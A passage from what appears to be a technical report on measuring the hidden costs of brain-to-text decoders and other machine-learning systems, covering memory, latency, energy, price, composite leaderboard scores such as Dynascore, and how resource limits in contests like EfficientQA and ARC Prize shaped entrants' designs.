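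A better score sometimes cost less, even at the frontier. In the standard setup, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The extra reasoning on each move let it finish the games in fewer moves, and the savings exceeded the cost of that reasoning.

The organisers also run contests that limit computation, and accuracy has risen under those limits. The best entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25% and that the winning systems could run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how, to meet the limit, the builders of one highly ranked entry fitted a model with 176 billion parameters onto four L4 graphics cards, which have 96 GB between them. The model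 would need 352 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the builders removed some of its components, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, and retrained it to recover the lost accuracy. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

### What brought the costs down

In brain-to-text, the costs that fell are memory and dependence on an outside company. These are the cheapest published ways of reaching three levels of accuracy on the '24 test, then and now:

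| WER | When first reached | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.76% or less | One decoder, 323 GB | One decoder, 9.4 GB |
| 7% or less, without merging separate decoders | BIT's cascade, about 320 GB | MAS-BIT, 12.7 GiB |
| 5.77% or less | Ten decoders, about 320 GB, and GPT-3.5 | Ten decoders with a small table, and an open model run locally |

The number of decoders in the last row has not changed. The systems with the lowest error rates in 2026, including BEST and MAS-BIT, still have to wait for the end of the sentence because they all use future input.

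The contests helped to reduce memory use. They supplied the recordings, a decoder to improve on, and a hidden test on which Feghhi and colleagues could show that using less memory did not reduce accuracy. They also produced decoders accurate enough for later teams to find worth compressing. But the ranking did not reward lower memory use. Feghhi and colleagues wanted decoders that patients could run at home, and Feng and colleagues wanted one for small devices. The memory requirement also affected researchers who had to rent larger servers. Entrants therefore shared part of this burden with users, which may be why it was among the first to fall.

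Brain-to-text decoders have no market like the one for language models, where a cheaper rival can take customers away. Until that changes, savings depend on researchers who choose to look for them, or on rules like ARC Prize's. Entrants can wait for the end of a sentence without penalty, and waiting improves their score. Zhang and colleagues list a causal version of MAS-BIT as future work, but it would probably get more words wrong and so rank lower under the rules of both Brain-to-Text contests.

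## How should the hidden costs be measured?

The compact decoder BEST is either 26 times or 2.6 times smaller than its rival BIT, depending on what one counts. These figures from Feng and colleagues compare the versions that use no n-gram table:

| Measure | BIT | BEST | BIT ÷ BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.53 billion | 59 million | 26 |
| Operations | 1,736 billion | 123 billion | 14 |
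| Time per sentence | 1,190 ms | 216 ms | 5.5 |
| Peak memory | 7.23 GiB | 2.79 GiB | 2.6 |

(Feng and colleagues label the operations as a rate per second, but these are presumably totals, since they treat a lower figure as better.) BEST wins on every row, so the choice of measure affects only the size of its lead, though in other comparisons that choice can change which system wins.

### Parameters and operations

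Parameters are the numbers a network learns during training. Anyone can count them without running the network, and the count gives a good idea of how much memory the network itself will take. It doesn't show how much computation the network does with each parameter.

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, showed how badly this can mislead. One of their examples is ViT-B, an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and processes the patches as a sequence:

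| Patch width | Sequence length | Parameters | Operations | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 785 | 86.5 million | 78.5 billion | 7.17 ms |
| 16 pixels | 197 | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 1.30 ms |
| 32 pixels | 50 | 88.2 million | 4.4 billion | 0.39 ms |
| 64 pixels | 17 | 95.3 million | 0.9 billion | 0.11 ms |

The version with the most parameters is about 65 times as fast as the one with the fewest, because its larger patches need a slightly bigger input layer but leave far fewer patches to process. The models are old, but the arithmetic still holds, including for brain-to-text encoders, whose designers choose how many milliseconds of neural activity to feed in at each step. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) also concludes that parameter counts should not stand in for energy use.

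Counting the multiplications and additions in one run of the model would have ranked the four versions correctly, and the count is the same on any hardware. But these operations don't all take the same time, because a graphics processor can do many at once only if none of them needs another's result. Replacing a large matrix with several small ones, a technique Dehghani and colleagues mention, can remove 75% of the operations and still make the model slower, because graphics processors handle one large multiplication better than several small ones.

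*FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026) repeated an older experiment on a newer graphics card, the RTX 4090. It timed image-network layers that each needed the same number of operations and, like the original study, found that their run times differed. The original study's formula for converting operations into time did not fit the new measurements. It generally gave times that were too short, and the measured times jumped and oscillated as the layers grew.

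Other recent tests differ on how closely operation counts track time, memory and energy. In *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), parameter and operation counts both correlated with all three at about 0.95 to 1. For the image networks in *CARB* (2026), operation counts correlated at 0.91 with energy and 0.89 with delay, but only 0.60 with memory. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found no correlation with energy on one programming task and a positive one on another. It counted operations for the longest allowed input, but the real inputs could be much shorter.

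Part of the disagreement probably comes from which models each team compared. Dehghani and colleagues note that most measures agree within one family of models but diverge between designs. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) fits this, since delay rose with the operation count within each of the two language models tested. Operation counts should therefore be fair for comparing two similar encoders. They are bad for comparing decoders with and without a large n-gram table, because looking up a word sequence takes almost no arithmetic. The 5-gram table that takes BEST from 5 GiB to 320 GiB adds almost nothing to its operation count.

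### Memory

Most computers need two figures for peak memory, because main memory and graphics memory are separate and a system can run out of either.

Peak memory also depends on how long the test lasts. A Transformer normally stores two lists of numbers for every past time step in every layer, so its memory grows for as long as the user goes on talking. With *L* layers and lists of length *d*, it holds this many numbers after *t* steps:

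$$S(t) = 2\,L\,d\,t$$

The Transformer that Feghhi and colleagues trained on the '25 recordings has 5 layers, uses lists of 384 numbers and processes 12.5 steps per second. At two bytes per number, it would store about 1 MB during a ten-second sentence and 5.5 GB over a 16-hour day if nothing were deleted. Feghhi and colleagues limited it to the last 20 seconds, with little effect on the phoneme error rate. Benchmark sentences last only seconds, so measuring peak memory on them would not have revealed the growth over a day or how much memory the limit saves.

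### Throughput and delay

RTFx measures throughput, but a user has to wait for the whole batch. For *B* recordings of *d* seconds each, the wait in seconds is:

$$T = \frac{B\,d}{\text{RTFx}}$$

Srivastav and colleagues report an RTFx of 418 for Canary Qwen. At that rate, a full batch of 64 ten-second clips takes 640 ÷ 418, or about 1.5 seconds. A clip processed alone would presumably take less than 1.5 seconds. It would take more than the 24 milliseconds found by dividing its length by 418, because one clip leaves much of the processor idle. We can't tell from RTFx where in that range it would fall.

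On a live server, the first clip in a batch also has to wait for the rest to arrive before processing starts. If 32 clips arrive every second, that wait is about two seconds.

*Decode Early, Verify Late* measures throughput and delay together by keeping several live audio streams open at once and timing, from the user's end, how long each final transcript takes. It defines a server's capacity as the largest measured load that meets the target delay, provided that every smaller load meets it too. This suits a company deciding how many machines to buy, but a bedside decoder has only one user, so the relevant measure there is the delay for a single stream.

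### When to start and stop the clock

Live systems show words before finalizing them, so they have two delays, one to the first output and one to the final output. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* measures from when the speaker finishes a word to when the word first appears on the screen. In the system's low-latency setting, the first correct word appears in under 200 milliseconds and words throughout the sentence in under 300, though these words may still change.

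A system's final output can come much later than its first output. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Google's speech service, which both transcribes a conversation and labels who is speaking. The text settled after about 1.5 seconds, but the speaker labels kept changing for another 16.5 to 31.3 seconds. The report lists the label delay as Google's delay, which greatly overstates the wait for anyone who only wants the words.

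For VibeVoice itself, the same report gives an "algorithmic delay", which covers only the time spent waiting for input:

$$\text{algorithmic delay} = \frac{C}{2} + \text{lookahead}$$

*C* is the length of each chunk of audio. A word waits half a chunk on average, plus the length of any future audio the model needs. The home speech implant uses 80-millisecond batches and a 160-millisecond wait, so its algorithmic delay is 40 + 160 = 200 milliseconds. This figure is the same on every machine and is a useful lower limit, but it leaves out computing time. The "average logical latency" in *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) also leaves it out. Comparing VibeVoice's algorithmic delay with its rivals' measured delays, which include computing and network time, favours VibeVoice.

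LightBeam's real-time factor of 0.14 on the '24 test is an average, which can hide slow sentences. Feghhi and colleagues also checked the slowest sentence and found that its factor stayed below 1 on an RTX 5090, which they take as evidence that the decoder is suitable for real-time use. But if processing can't start until the user has finished, as with the '24 encoder, a factor of 0.9 would mean a nine-second wait after a ten-second sentence. The median and 95th percentile of the wait, in seconds, would be more informative. Averages can also hide pauses within a sentence. LightBeam, for example, takes longer on the steps that use its large language model.

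Timings also depend on the test machine, so the Open ASR Leaderboard runs every open system on the same type of graphics card. Even relative speeds don't always carry over to other hardware. Dehghani and colleagues point to designs that run at very different speeds on graphics processors and on Google's TPU chips. Software also affects timings. The study that Barba Roque and Cruz repeated did not report its software library or driver versions, so they can't tell how much of the change came from the new graphics card.

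### Energy and money

Energy use matters for anything that runs on a battery, and researchers have to measure it directly. A common shortcut is to multiply the processor's rated power by the running time. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that this overstated energy use by a factor of up to 4.1, because the processors drew much less than their rated power. Measuring is practical even for a leaderboard. *Small is Sufficient* (2025) ran 17 of the Open ASR Leaderboard's models on one graphics card to compare their energy use with their size.

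Energy measurements should also specify whether they include loading the model. In *Safeguarding Privacy in Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (2025), transcribing about six seconds of speech on a small device used 30.6 joules, and loading the model beforehand used another 4.1. A decoder that stays on all day loads its model once, so adding the loading energy to every sentence would overstate its energy use by more than a tenth.

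Measuring the costs in money puts them all in one unit, which is also the unit users budget in. But prices also depend on profit margins and local electricity rates, and they change over time. A patient who owns the computer pays mostly at the start, while someone using a hosted service pays for every sentence.

Companies can sometimes put a price on delay as well. Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank*, cite an estimate from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that every 100 milliseconds saved raises revenue by 0.6%. Nobody has a comparable figure for how delay affects a paralysed person trying to join a conversation.

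### Where the system ends

Each of these measures depends on which components the researchers include. For example, Feng and colleagues list 59 million parameters for all three versions of BEST, with or without an n-gram table. Leaving the table out is defensible because it isn't a neural network, but the count then covers only part of the decoder.

The 59 million figure is also well below the 244 million parameters of Whisper small, which BEST uses to produce text, and the paper doesn't explain how the parameters were counted. The figure may cover only the parameters that the team trained, since they left most of Whisper unchanged. BIT's 1.53 billion appears to include its entire 1.5-billion-parameter language model. With all of Whisper small added, BEST would have about 300 million parameters. That is still far fewer than BIT has, but it is a fifth of BIT's total instead of the 4% that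 Feng and colleagues report. They also list the organisers' baseline at 5.7 billion parameters, fewer than its OPT model has by itself.

A workable rule is to include anything whose removal would change the error rate. That covers the n-gram table and any software that filters the input. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper behind a voice activity detector, a small program that discards audio it judges to be silence. The detector leaves Whisper less audio to process, but on 16 whispered messages from one speaker, the word error rate (WER) rose from 10.1% without the detector to 51.4% with it. A paper that measured computation with the detector and accuracy without it would be combining figures from two different systems.

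The measurements should also include hosted models. A call to GPT-3.5 uses almost no memory or computation on the user's device, so measuring only the device rewards entrants for sending the hardest work elsewhere. Outsiders can't measure how much memory OpenAI uses, but they can report how many calls each sentence needs, what the calls cost, how long they take and what the system does when the connection fails.

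Training is easy to leave out because it happens before anyone uses the system. Bruch and colleagues separate training costs from usage costs, and count the number of training examples as a cost in itself. For a speech implant, those examples take a patient's time and energy. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80–90% of machine-learning computing goes into using models. Those estimates are a reason to care less about training when a company can spread one training run over a great many users, but a brain-to-text decoder may have only one user.

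Even so, moving work from use to training can be worthwhile. Feng and colleagues trained BEST on the '25 recordings in under four hours, not counting Whisper's original training. The man who made those recordings produced 139,364 sentences at home. Spread over those sentences, four hours of training adds about a tenth of a second to each, which is about half the time BEST takes to decode a sentence on a small computer. If the decoder needed retraining from scratch every month, training would take more time than decoding.

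### What a paper should report

*From Neurons to Conversation* lists six things to evaluate in a speech implant, with a common pitfall for each:

| Dimension | Example measures | Common pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Word and phoneme errors | A strong language model can inflate it |
| Latency | Delay through the whole system | Researchers often leave it out or time only part of the system |
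| Information rate | Words per minute | It can hide how much an error changes the meaning |
| Robustness | Accuracy across days or with electrodes missing | Few teams test it outside the laboratory |
| Calibration and uncertainty | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Many studies omit it |
| Usability and workload | Questionnaires on effort and ease of use | Researchers often treat it as anecdote |

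The review recommends reporting latency separately for recording the signal, preparing it, running the decoder, applying the language model and displaying the result. That would show which stage is worth speeding up. It also recommends testing how much of the accuracy depends on the language model.

The table covers burdens that no count of operations would reveal, such as fatigue. But it has no row for memory, energy or price, so a decoder that needs 320 GB could do well on all six dimensions. A paper whose costs others can compare would need to add some figures, all for the version that produced its headline error rate:

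- every component included, with the size of each network and n-gram table
- peak main memory and peak graphics memory, and the length of the longest input
- the delay from the end of speech to the final text for one user, as a median, a 95th percentile and a maximum, plus the delay to the first words if the system works live
- throughput and batch size, if the system is meant for a server
- the hardware, the software versions and the number of bits per parameter
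- for hosted models, the version, the calls per sentence, and the price on a given date
- training time, the amount of recording the user must provide, and how often both have to be repeated
- measured energy per sentence, if the device runs on a battery

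## How can several criteria be combined in one evaluation, and does that change what people build?

Limits on a system's size have led contest entrants to build much smaller systems. In a 2020 question-answering contest, one team got 26.8% of questions right with a 29 MB system, while the organisers' baseline needed 5.65 GB to get 28%. It is much harder to find cases where entrants changed their designs because a leaderboard listed resource use in a column or included it in a score.

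### Four ways to rank the same systems

The three hypothetical systems from earlier can rank in almost any order, depending on how the evaluation combines the criteria. System A has a WER of 5% and an RTFx of 20, and it needs 40 GB of memory. System B has a WER of 6% and an RTFx of 200, and it needs 8 GB. System C has a WER of 7% and an RTFx of 100, and it needs 2 GB.

| Design | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
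| Extra columns | Rank by WER and show speed and memory alongside | A, B, C |
| Hard limit | Rank by WER among systems under 10 GB | B, C |
| Separate tracks | Run one contest without a limit, one under 10 GB and one under 4 GB | A, B and C win one each |
| Composite score | Combine all three figures into one number | B, A, C, with the weights used below |

The easiest option is to add a column for each extra criterion, as the Open ASR Leaderboard does for speed. The organisers can also mark the Pareto frontier, but all three systems here are on it, so readers still have to choose between them.

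A hard limit gives a clear order, but it treats 9 GB and 1 GB alike, so B's builders gain nothing by shrinking their system further. Organisers can instead require a minimum accuracy and rank by resource use. If they accept any WER up to 7% and rank by memory, the order is C, B, A, the reverse of the usual leaderboard.

Separate tracks suit users with different machines, but each track gets fewer entrants. Organizers can also build some criteria into the test itself. FALCON, for example, ranks decoders only on data from days after the training data ends.

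A composite score ranks every system, but someone has to decide how many gigabytes are worth one percentage point of accuracy.

### Dynascore's exchange rates

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, proposed estimating those rates from the systems already on the leaderboard. Their score, called Dynascore, takes four steps:

1. Turn every cost into something users want more of. On a machine with 48 GB, for example, a system that uses 40 GB saves 8 GB.
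2. Sort the systems by accuracy. For each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in memory saved by the difference in accuracy, ignoring the sign. The average over all pairs is the exchange rate between memory and accuracy.
3. Divide each system's memory saved by this rate, which converts it into points of accuracy. Do the same for speed and any other criterion.
4. Take a weighted average. By default, accuracy gets half the weight and the other criteria share the rest equally.

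With *n* systems in order of accuracy, the exchange rate for a criterion *M* and the final score are:

$$r_M = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\text{acc}(x_i)-\text{acc}(x_{i+1})}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{r_M}$$

Going from A to B gives up one point of accuracy and saves 32 GB, and going from B to C gives up another point and saves 6 GB. The exchange rate is therefore 19 GB per point. The same calculation for speed gives 140 units of RTFx per point. B's score is then:

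$$0.5 \times 94 + 0.25 \times \frac{40}{19} + 0.25 \times \frac{200}{140} \approx 47.9$$

A gets 47.6 and C gets 47.3, so B comes first.

On the Dynaboard website, users could change the weights and see the ranking update. The platform ran every model on the same kind of hardware, so it had speed and memory figures for all of them. Ma and colleagues tried it on four language tasks. With the default weights, the most accurate model, DeBERTa, came first on all four. For one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, they then shifted weight to speed and memory, and FastText, a simple older model, rose from last place to third. It overtook the much larger T5, although it scored 53 on the task and T5 scored 73.

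At the bottom of the default ranking for that task, a dummy system that always gave the most common answer beat FastText, even though the dummy scored only 36 on the task. Two of the other criteria, fairness and robustness, measured whether a model's answers stayed the same when testers swapped names or added typing errors. The dummy ignored its input, so it got full marks on both.

### Four search systems under different weights

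*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) applied Dynascore to four systems that search a large collection for the passage that answers a query. BM25 matches words, and the other three use neural networks. One of these, ColBERTv2, has small, medium and large settings, and the larger settings examine more candidate passages. The accuracy measure gives a query 100 points if the right passage comes first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on down to tenth place, then averages over all queries.

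These are the results on MS MARCO, a standard set of web queries, using a rented machine with 16 processor threads and 32 GB of memory:

| System | Accuracy | Delay per query | Cost per million queries | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2, medium | 39.7 | 63 ms | $10.09 | 19.13 |
| ColBERTv2, small | 39.4 | 51 ms | $8.19 | 19.12 |
| ColBERTv2, large | 39.7 | 86 ms | $13.88 | 18.86 |
| BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | 33 ms | $5.38 | 18.64 |
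| DPR | 31.7 | 19 ms | $2.97 | 15.64 |
| BM25 | 18.7 | 9 ms | $1.43 | 9.25 |

The default weights put half the score on accuracy and a quarter each on delay and cost, yet the order is almost the same as for accuracy alone. Judging by the published scores, one point of accuracy offsets about $21 per million queries, or about 67 milliseconds of delay. The systems in the table differ by 21 points of accuracy but by only $12 per million queries and 77 milliseconds, so cost and delay change the order only when systems are close in accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore include cost and delay in its score and still rank systems mainly by accuracy.

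The winning system depended on both the weights and the test queries. With 40% on accuracy, 40% on cost and 20% on delay, the small version of ColBERTv2 came first. BT-SPLADE-L generally won when delay and cost counted much more than accuracy. When Santhanam and colleagues gave cost only 1% of the weight and delay 24%, renting a graphics card for ColBERTv2 became worthwhile, which it was not under most other weights. With the default weights, the large version of ColBERTv2 won on a second set of queries that differed from those used to train the systems.

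### Are the weights arbitrary?

Dynascore derives its exchange rates between criteria from the systems that people happen to have submitted, not from asking users what they would give up on one criterion to gain on another. Its default weight of one half for accuracy is a judgement call. Ma and colleagues present both the rates and the weight as a starting point for users to adjust.

Adding a system can also change how the others rank. Suppose a fourth system, D, has the same speed and memory as A but a WER of 5.9%. Nobody should choose D, because A is more accurate and equal on everything else. But D is only 0.1 points more accurate than B and uses 32 GB more memory, which counts as 320 GB per point for that pair. The average rate for memory rises from 19 to 109 GB per point, and the rate for speed from 140 to 633. Savings in memory and time now count for much less, so A overtakes B, by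 47.5 to 47.2, although neither system has changed. An entrant could exploit this by submitting a slightly worse copy of their own system.

Defenders of composite scores point out that ranking by accuracy alone also sets weights, giving zero to every other criterion, but this doesn't show that any other particular set of weights is right. Organisers can fix the exchange rates between criteria before the contest opens, so that new entries can't change them. They can also publish the winner for a wide range of weights, as Santhanam and colleagues did, to show where the choice of weights matters. With fixed exchange rates, a system that is worse than another on every criterion can't finish ahead of it, whichever positive weights are chosen.

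### Measures based on information theory

Researchers who work on brain-computer interfaces have long had a measure that combines accuracy, vocabulary size and speed without anyone choosing weights. Wolpaw's information transfer rate counts how many bits of information get through per minute. If the user picks one of *N* equally likely words and the decoder is right with probability *P*, each attempt conveys

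$$B = \log_2 N - \left[P\log_2\frac{1}{P} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{N-1}{1-P}\right]$$

bits. The first term is the information in a perfectly decoded choice, and the bracket is the uncertainty that errors leave behind. If each attempt takes τ seconds, the rate is 60*B*/τ bits per minute.

The formula assumes that every word is equally likely and equally easy to decode, and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any other word. None of these assumptions holds for speech. People say "the" far more often than "glosses", and decoders confuse "glasses" with "classes" more often than with "kitchen".

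The formula also weighs speed against accuracy in a way that may not match users' preferences. Suppose two decoders each have a 1,000-word vocabulary. One gets 95% of words right at 40 words a minute, and the other gets 70% right at 64 words a minute. The formula gives them 367 and 390 bits per minute, so the second decoder scores higher even though it gets nearly one word in three wrong.

Jiménez and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*, found this preference for speed in recordings from 63 people using EEG systems. These systems become more accurate if they repeat the measurement before deciding, which takes longer. The researchers tuned when the systems stopped, either to maximise the information transfer rate or to maximise a weighted sum:

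$$\alpha \times \text{share of repetitions saved} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{share of accuracy kept}$$

In two of the three set-ups, tuning for the information transfer rate had nearly the same effect as setting α between 0.7 and 0.8, which puts most of the weight on speed. In one dataset, about 60% of the results tuned that way reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 90% when α was 0.25. A measure based on theory can therefore still contain weights, even if they aren't stated. With α, a designer can choose a high value for a typing program and a low one for a wheelchair.

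Jayalath and colleagues extended the same theory in 2026 to account for words that a decoder doesn't support. Their measure, open-vocabulary mutual information, is:

$$I_{\text{OVMI}}(S) = C(S) \times I(X;Y \mid X \in S)$$

Here *S* is the decoder's vocabulary, *X* is the word the user wants and *Y* is the decoder's output. *C*(*S*) is the probability that the wanted word is in the vocabulary, and the second factor is the information conveyed in that case. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely words, the perfect 50-word decoder conveys log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, for each word it supports. Multiplying by its 5% coverage gives an average of 0.28 bits per word the user wants. The 1,000-word decoder, which gets half of its words right, averages 3.98 bits, about 14 times as much.

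The evaluation accounts for users' preferences through a list of words they are likely to want. The 50-word decoder that Willett and colleagues tested in 2023 conveyed 6.4% of the available information when measured against everyday spoken English, but 40.4% when measured against a core vocabulary for people who use communication aids. Scores for their 125,000-word decoder varied much less, from 72.0% to 76.2% across four word lists.

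The measure is better than accuracy for comparing studies with different vocabularies, but it leaves out delay and computation. Multiplying it by words per minute gives a rate, though a decoder that shows nothing until the end of a sentence can have the same rate as one that shows each word immediately. A 320 GB decoder and a 10 GB decoder also score the same if they produce the same words. Using the measure would probably change little on the Brain-to-Text leaderboards, where decoders typically support nearly every word a user might want.

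### What entrants built under a size limit

The best evidence that evaluation rules change how people design systems comes from a contest in answering questions that people had typed into Google. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest's four tracks. A system's size included all the program code, neural networks and stored text it needed.

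| Track | Best result | What the winning system searched |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 54.0% correct | English Wikipedia |
| Under 6 GiB | 53.3% correct | 18.8 million passages from Wikipedia, compressed |
| Under 500 MiB | 33.4% correct | 2.3 million generated questions with their answers |
| Smallest system with at least 25% correct | 29 MB | 40,000 generated questions with their answers |

(These figures come from automatic marking. Human judges put a different entry first in the 500 MiB track.)

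Staying under 6 GiB lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Entrants in that track found a lot they could discard. One team left out Wikipedia pages with fewer than 40 views a month and compressed the rest without losing accuracy. The winners used a classifier to discard passages and stored each number describing a passage in two bits.

Researchers from University College London and Facebook won both of the smallest tracks with two versions of one system. The 500 MiB version finds the stored question most like the new one and returns its answer. For the other track, the team cut the number of generated questions from 2.3 million to 40,000, replaced a neural search with word matching, and used a smaller network to choose among the results. Accuracy fell from 33.4% to 26.8%, just above the 25% that the rules required. A team competing only on accuracy would have had no reason to build the second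 version.

The ARC Prize's limits similarly led entrants to fit a 176-billion-parameter model onto four small graphics cards. In the 2024 Brain-to-Text contest, which had no such limits, none of the leading teams removed the 5-gram table that took up most of the memory.

This comparison isn't a controlled experiment. EfficientQA had only 18 teams, and its limits may have attracted people who already wanted to build small systems. But Facebook researchers also built a larger system for the unlimited track, which used Wikipedia's tables and lists as well as its text.

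Accuracy rankings, by contrast, can push developers toward larger systems. *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards* (Santy and Bhattacharya, 2021) gives ALBERT as an example. ALBERT was designed to be a small, efficient language model, but its developers also released a much larger version to compete on a leaderboard. BrainWhisperer's developers did much the same when they entered its 300 GB path in the 2025 contest rather than its 2 GB one.

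### Leaderboards that show cost

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as browsing the web or editing code. Agents can run up large bills by calling the model hundreds of times on one task. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations should control for this cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which plots accuracy against dollar cost and marks the Pareto frontier. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in total.

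The plots showed a lot of waste. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for each benchmark. In a web-browsing test, an agent that cost $171 to run was two points more accurate than one that cost $1,577. More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

A buyer who splits tasks between two agents on HAL's frontier can get a cost and accuracy between theirs. Splitting doesn't lower the memory requirement in the same way, because a patient who alternated between systems A and B would still need 40 GB for A.

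HAL's results show that cost data would help buyers, but they provide little evidence of how developers respond, because Kapoor and colleagues chose the agents and ran them. HAL also had little time to influence anyone. As of November 2026, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website, the team had paused adding new models so it could concentrate on measuring reliability. The site's front page still lists the top three agents on each benchmark in order of accuracy, with the cost underneath. On a scientific programming test, two agents tie at 9.2%, but the one listed first cost $111.11 to run and the other cost $1.74.

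The frontier itself is uncertain. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalysed HAL's records on seven benchmarks and tested whether each step along the frontier, from one agent to the next more expensive one, brought a statistically significant gain in accuracy. In 27 of 35 cases it did not.

Small test sets are the main reason. Suppose two agents attempt the same *n* tasks, get different results on *m* of them, and the same agent does better every time. The probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance is

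$$p = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

which falls below 5% only when *m* is at least six. The smallest gap that can count as significant is therefore 6/*n*, or 12.5 percentage points on the 48 software-repair tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies used. Real agents each succeed on some tasks where the other fails, so the gap usually has to be larger. On those tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78 and beat one that cost $34.16 by 14.6 points, which was not enough. That doesn't make the two equally good, but a buyer can't tell from these results whether the extra $137 bought anything.

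Other developers now work on reducing cost. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) describes a method for automatically improving an agent's software, either for quality and cost together or for the lowest cost at a required quality. This suggests demand for cheaper agents, but the people who pay to run them have reason to want lower costs even without a leaderboard.

Two other benchmarks measure computing resources in more technical detail. *NeuroBench* (2023), for computing methods inspired by the brain, measures whether a network's answers are correct, how much memory it uses, how many of its connections and signals are zero, and how many operations it performs. A designer can use these figures to estimate how fast the network would run on a chip and how much power it would need. However, requiring these measurements is not evidence that anyone built a smaller network because of them.

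The server test in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for machine-learning hardware and software, scores a system by how many requests it can handle per second while meeting limits on response time and accuracy. Nearly all the answers must arrive within a set time, and accuracy must stay close to a reference model's. A vendor therefore can't raise its score by processing requests in huge batches that keep users waiting. But in the main division everyone runs the same models, so the limits affect how vendors run a model more than which models researchers design.

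So far, the clearest changes in design have come from rules that disqualify systems that use too many resources or rank systems by size. Extra columns in results tables have mostly helped people choose among existing systems. They may still influence developers slowly by changing what buyers choose, but that would be hard to separate from the effect of buyers' bills on those choices.

### Loopholes, effort and missing figures

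Entrants optimise whatever the organisers measure. EfficientQA measured the size of a system's files on disk before the system ran, so teams used strong file-compression programs, and one team built its search index only at run time. The rules allowed both methods, but neither reduces the memory a system needs while it answers questions. To limit the memory a patient's decoder needs, organisers would have to measure peak memory during use.

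Cost figures can also be wrong without anyone cheating. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated HAL's costs from the records of each run. They estimated one cost at $41.76, while the published figure was $489.29, apparently because the logs had counted reused text twice. Some runs of OpenAI's o3 appeared five times too expensive because the leaderboard had used an old price list. The choice of test tasks also affects the estimate. Software-repair tasks that most agents failed cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty, so a test of only medium tasks would have underestimated the full cost by about 20%.

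The extra work for entrants depends on the criterion. Santy and Bhattacharya rate model size and delay as easy to report, robustness and social bias as harder, and qualities such as fluency, which often need human judges, as hardest. Meeting a strict limit takes far more work than reporting a figure. The standard packages for deep-learning software were too big for the smallest EfficientQA systems, so their builders had to find unusual ways to compile their programs.

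If the organisers run the systems themselves, they take on that burden. Kapoor and colleagues left one model out of the web-browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Srinivasan and Menzies found a cheaper way to choose an agent, called successive halving, in which testers spend a little on testing every agent, drop the worse half, and repeat with the rest. On the software-repair tasks, testing all 34 agent runs in full cost about $5,400. Successive halving required $354 to have an 80% chance of picking an agent that was within budget and not significantly worse than the best affordable one. That result assumes testers know each task's cost in advance, which they usually don't.

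Missing figures are a harder problem for any combined score. When Santhanam and colleagues collected published results for search systems, one of the two most accurate had no figures for delay or hardware, so they could not compare it with the others on cost. For another system, two teams had reported different delays, 220 and 691 milliseconds. Running every system on the same machine supplies the missing figures and makes the timings comparable, but the organisers can do this only if they can get hold of the systems.

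Evaluators can't measure how much computation a closed commercial model uses, and its price is a poor substitute. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which made the model look far more efficient on a chart of accuracy against cost, whether or not it needed less computation. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace the model behind a service without telling anyone, so even an accurate cost figure may describe a model the service no longer uses.

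EfficientQA avoided this in its three limited tracks by accepting only self-contained systems that the organisers could run themselves. The same rule in the 2024 Brain-to-Text contest would have excluded both entries that used GPT-3.5, including the winner.
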